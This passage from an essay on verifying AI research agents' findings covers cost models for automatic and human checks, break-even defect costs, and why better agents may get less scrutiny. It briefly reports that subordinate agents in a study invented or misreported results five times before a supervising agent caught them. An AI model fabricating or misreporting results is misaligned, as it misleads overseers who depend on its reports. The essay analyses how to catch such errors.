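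A team should generally start with the test that takes the least human time per candidate it rejects. Suppose 25 of 100 candidates are right. An automatic test takes three minutes of human time per candidate and rejects 45 of the 75 wrong candidates and one of the 25 right ones, which works out to about 0.1 hours per rejection. A person then spends 2.2 hours on each of the remaining 54 candidates, judges them all correctly, and accepts 24. Including supervision, each accepted finding takes about 7.2 hours of human time, compared with 10.8 without the automatic test.

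The time saving nearly disappears if the automatic test rejects good findings. If it rejected 10 of the 25 correct candidates instead of one, each accepted finding would take 10.3 hours and the team would lose 40% of the true findings. This is a real risk because careful explanations by human experts scored worst on Parkhamchuk and Payne's automatic tests. An automatic test should therefore reject a finding outright only for failures that are hard to excuse, such as missing data or a result that contradicts the conclusion.

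A quick test also isn't always worth running early. A one-hour test that rejects a tenth of the candidates takes 10 hours per rejection, while the 2.2-hour human check takes about 2.9 hours per rejection if it rejects three-quarters of them.

### What better models will make cheaper

As models improve, agents should need less human help to rerun code, write controls, replicate an experiment and search logs for missing runs. They can already do some of this. In the two-paper study, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Supervision may also take less effort, and fewer candidates may fail.

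People will probably keep doing other work for longer, including deciding which question matters, what would count as failure and whether a label goes beyond what the test measured. They also have to keep checking samples of the findings that every model accepted.

Current models are also poor at judging which objections matter most. In the two-paper study, the agents' automatic reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the experts, including the handpicked data, but listed them among minor complaints. They also gave milder final ratings than the experts, although the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Someone who read only those reviews would have known the papers had problems but might have fixed the wrong ones.

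Even if all the checking were automatic, half an hour of supervision per candidate would limit the speedup in the 40-hour example to a factor of 20, assuming one candidate in four survives.

A better agent may not lead to fewer accepted errors, because people will check it less. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra hour catches a smaller share of the errors. If finding an error takes one hour on average, one hour of checking catches 63% of errors, two hours 86% and three hours 95%. Checking is worthwhile only while the agent's error rate is above

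$$q^{\dagger}=\frac{\kappa}{C-R}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error, $C$ is the cost of an error that gets through, and $R$ is the cost of dealing with one that someone catches. If these are 1, 21 and 1 hours, the limit is 5%.

In this model, if an agent is wrong 40% of the time, the best choice is to check each finding for about 2.1 hours, which leaves undetected errors in 5% of all findings. If the agent improves and is wrong only 20% of the time, the best checking time falls to 1.4 hours, but undetected errors remain in 5% of findings, so the results are no more reliable. A tool that halved the time needed to find an error would reduce that share to about 2.5%.

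The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that each finding has at most one important error and that the reviewer knows the agent's true error rate. It is still a good reason to invest in faster tests as well as better agents. A program that automatically compares every ablation with ablations of random components would make errors easier to find, whichever agent did the work.

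### The cost of a wrong finding

One view is that heavy standards waste most of what agents offer. Agents can produce thousands of findings, most of which nobody will ever use, so checking all of them thoroughly may take more work than the mistakes would justify. Google DeepMind recommends setting a time limit on exploratory research and then validating the work on a proxy task, which fits this view fairly well because a proxy task is much lighter than a full set of tests.

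The opposing view is that unverified output isn't a gain. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is also partly automated. On this view, an unchecked report only adds to the many hypotheses researchers already have.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm results from accepting a wrong finding. Suppose 25 of 100 candidate findings are correct, and a team can choose between two checks that both accept all 25. The light check takes 15 minutes per candidate and also accepts 15 wrong findings, while the full check takes 2.2 hours per candidate and accepts three wrong ones.

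| Check | Total human hours | Right findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 75 | 25 | 15 | 21 |
| Full | 270 | 25 | 3 | 4.1 |

The apparent speedup strongly favours the light check, partly because the formula counts wrong findings as accepted output, so a lax check raises $p$ as well as lowering $c$. But the full check takes 195 more hours and stops 12 more wrong findings, so it is worthwhile if each of those findings would waste more than about 16 hours. Lijo calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost.

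A wrong label that wastes half an hour of someone's browsing doesn't justify 16 hours of checking, so the light check is the better choice. If another researcher would spend a month building on the finding, the full check is easily worth the time. For a release decision, the possible damage is so large that the team should choose the tests first and accept whatever speedup remains.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time is lost to wrong interpretability findings. A team could start by recording how many hours of later work it abandons because an earlier finding was wrong. It should include other teams' hours where it can, since the people who skip a check are often not the ones who lose time to the error.

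Until a team has such figures, it is usually safer to check too much than too little. In Lijo's model, if errors are common enough that checking is clearly worthwhile, the loss from assuming the agent is ten times more reliable than it is is almost five times the loss from assuming it is ten times less reliable. Lijo also tested a model reviewer on short briefs containing nine financial figures each. When the prompt understated the writer's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the correct rate.
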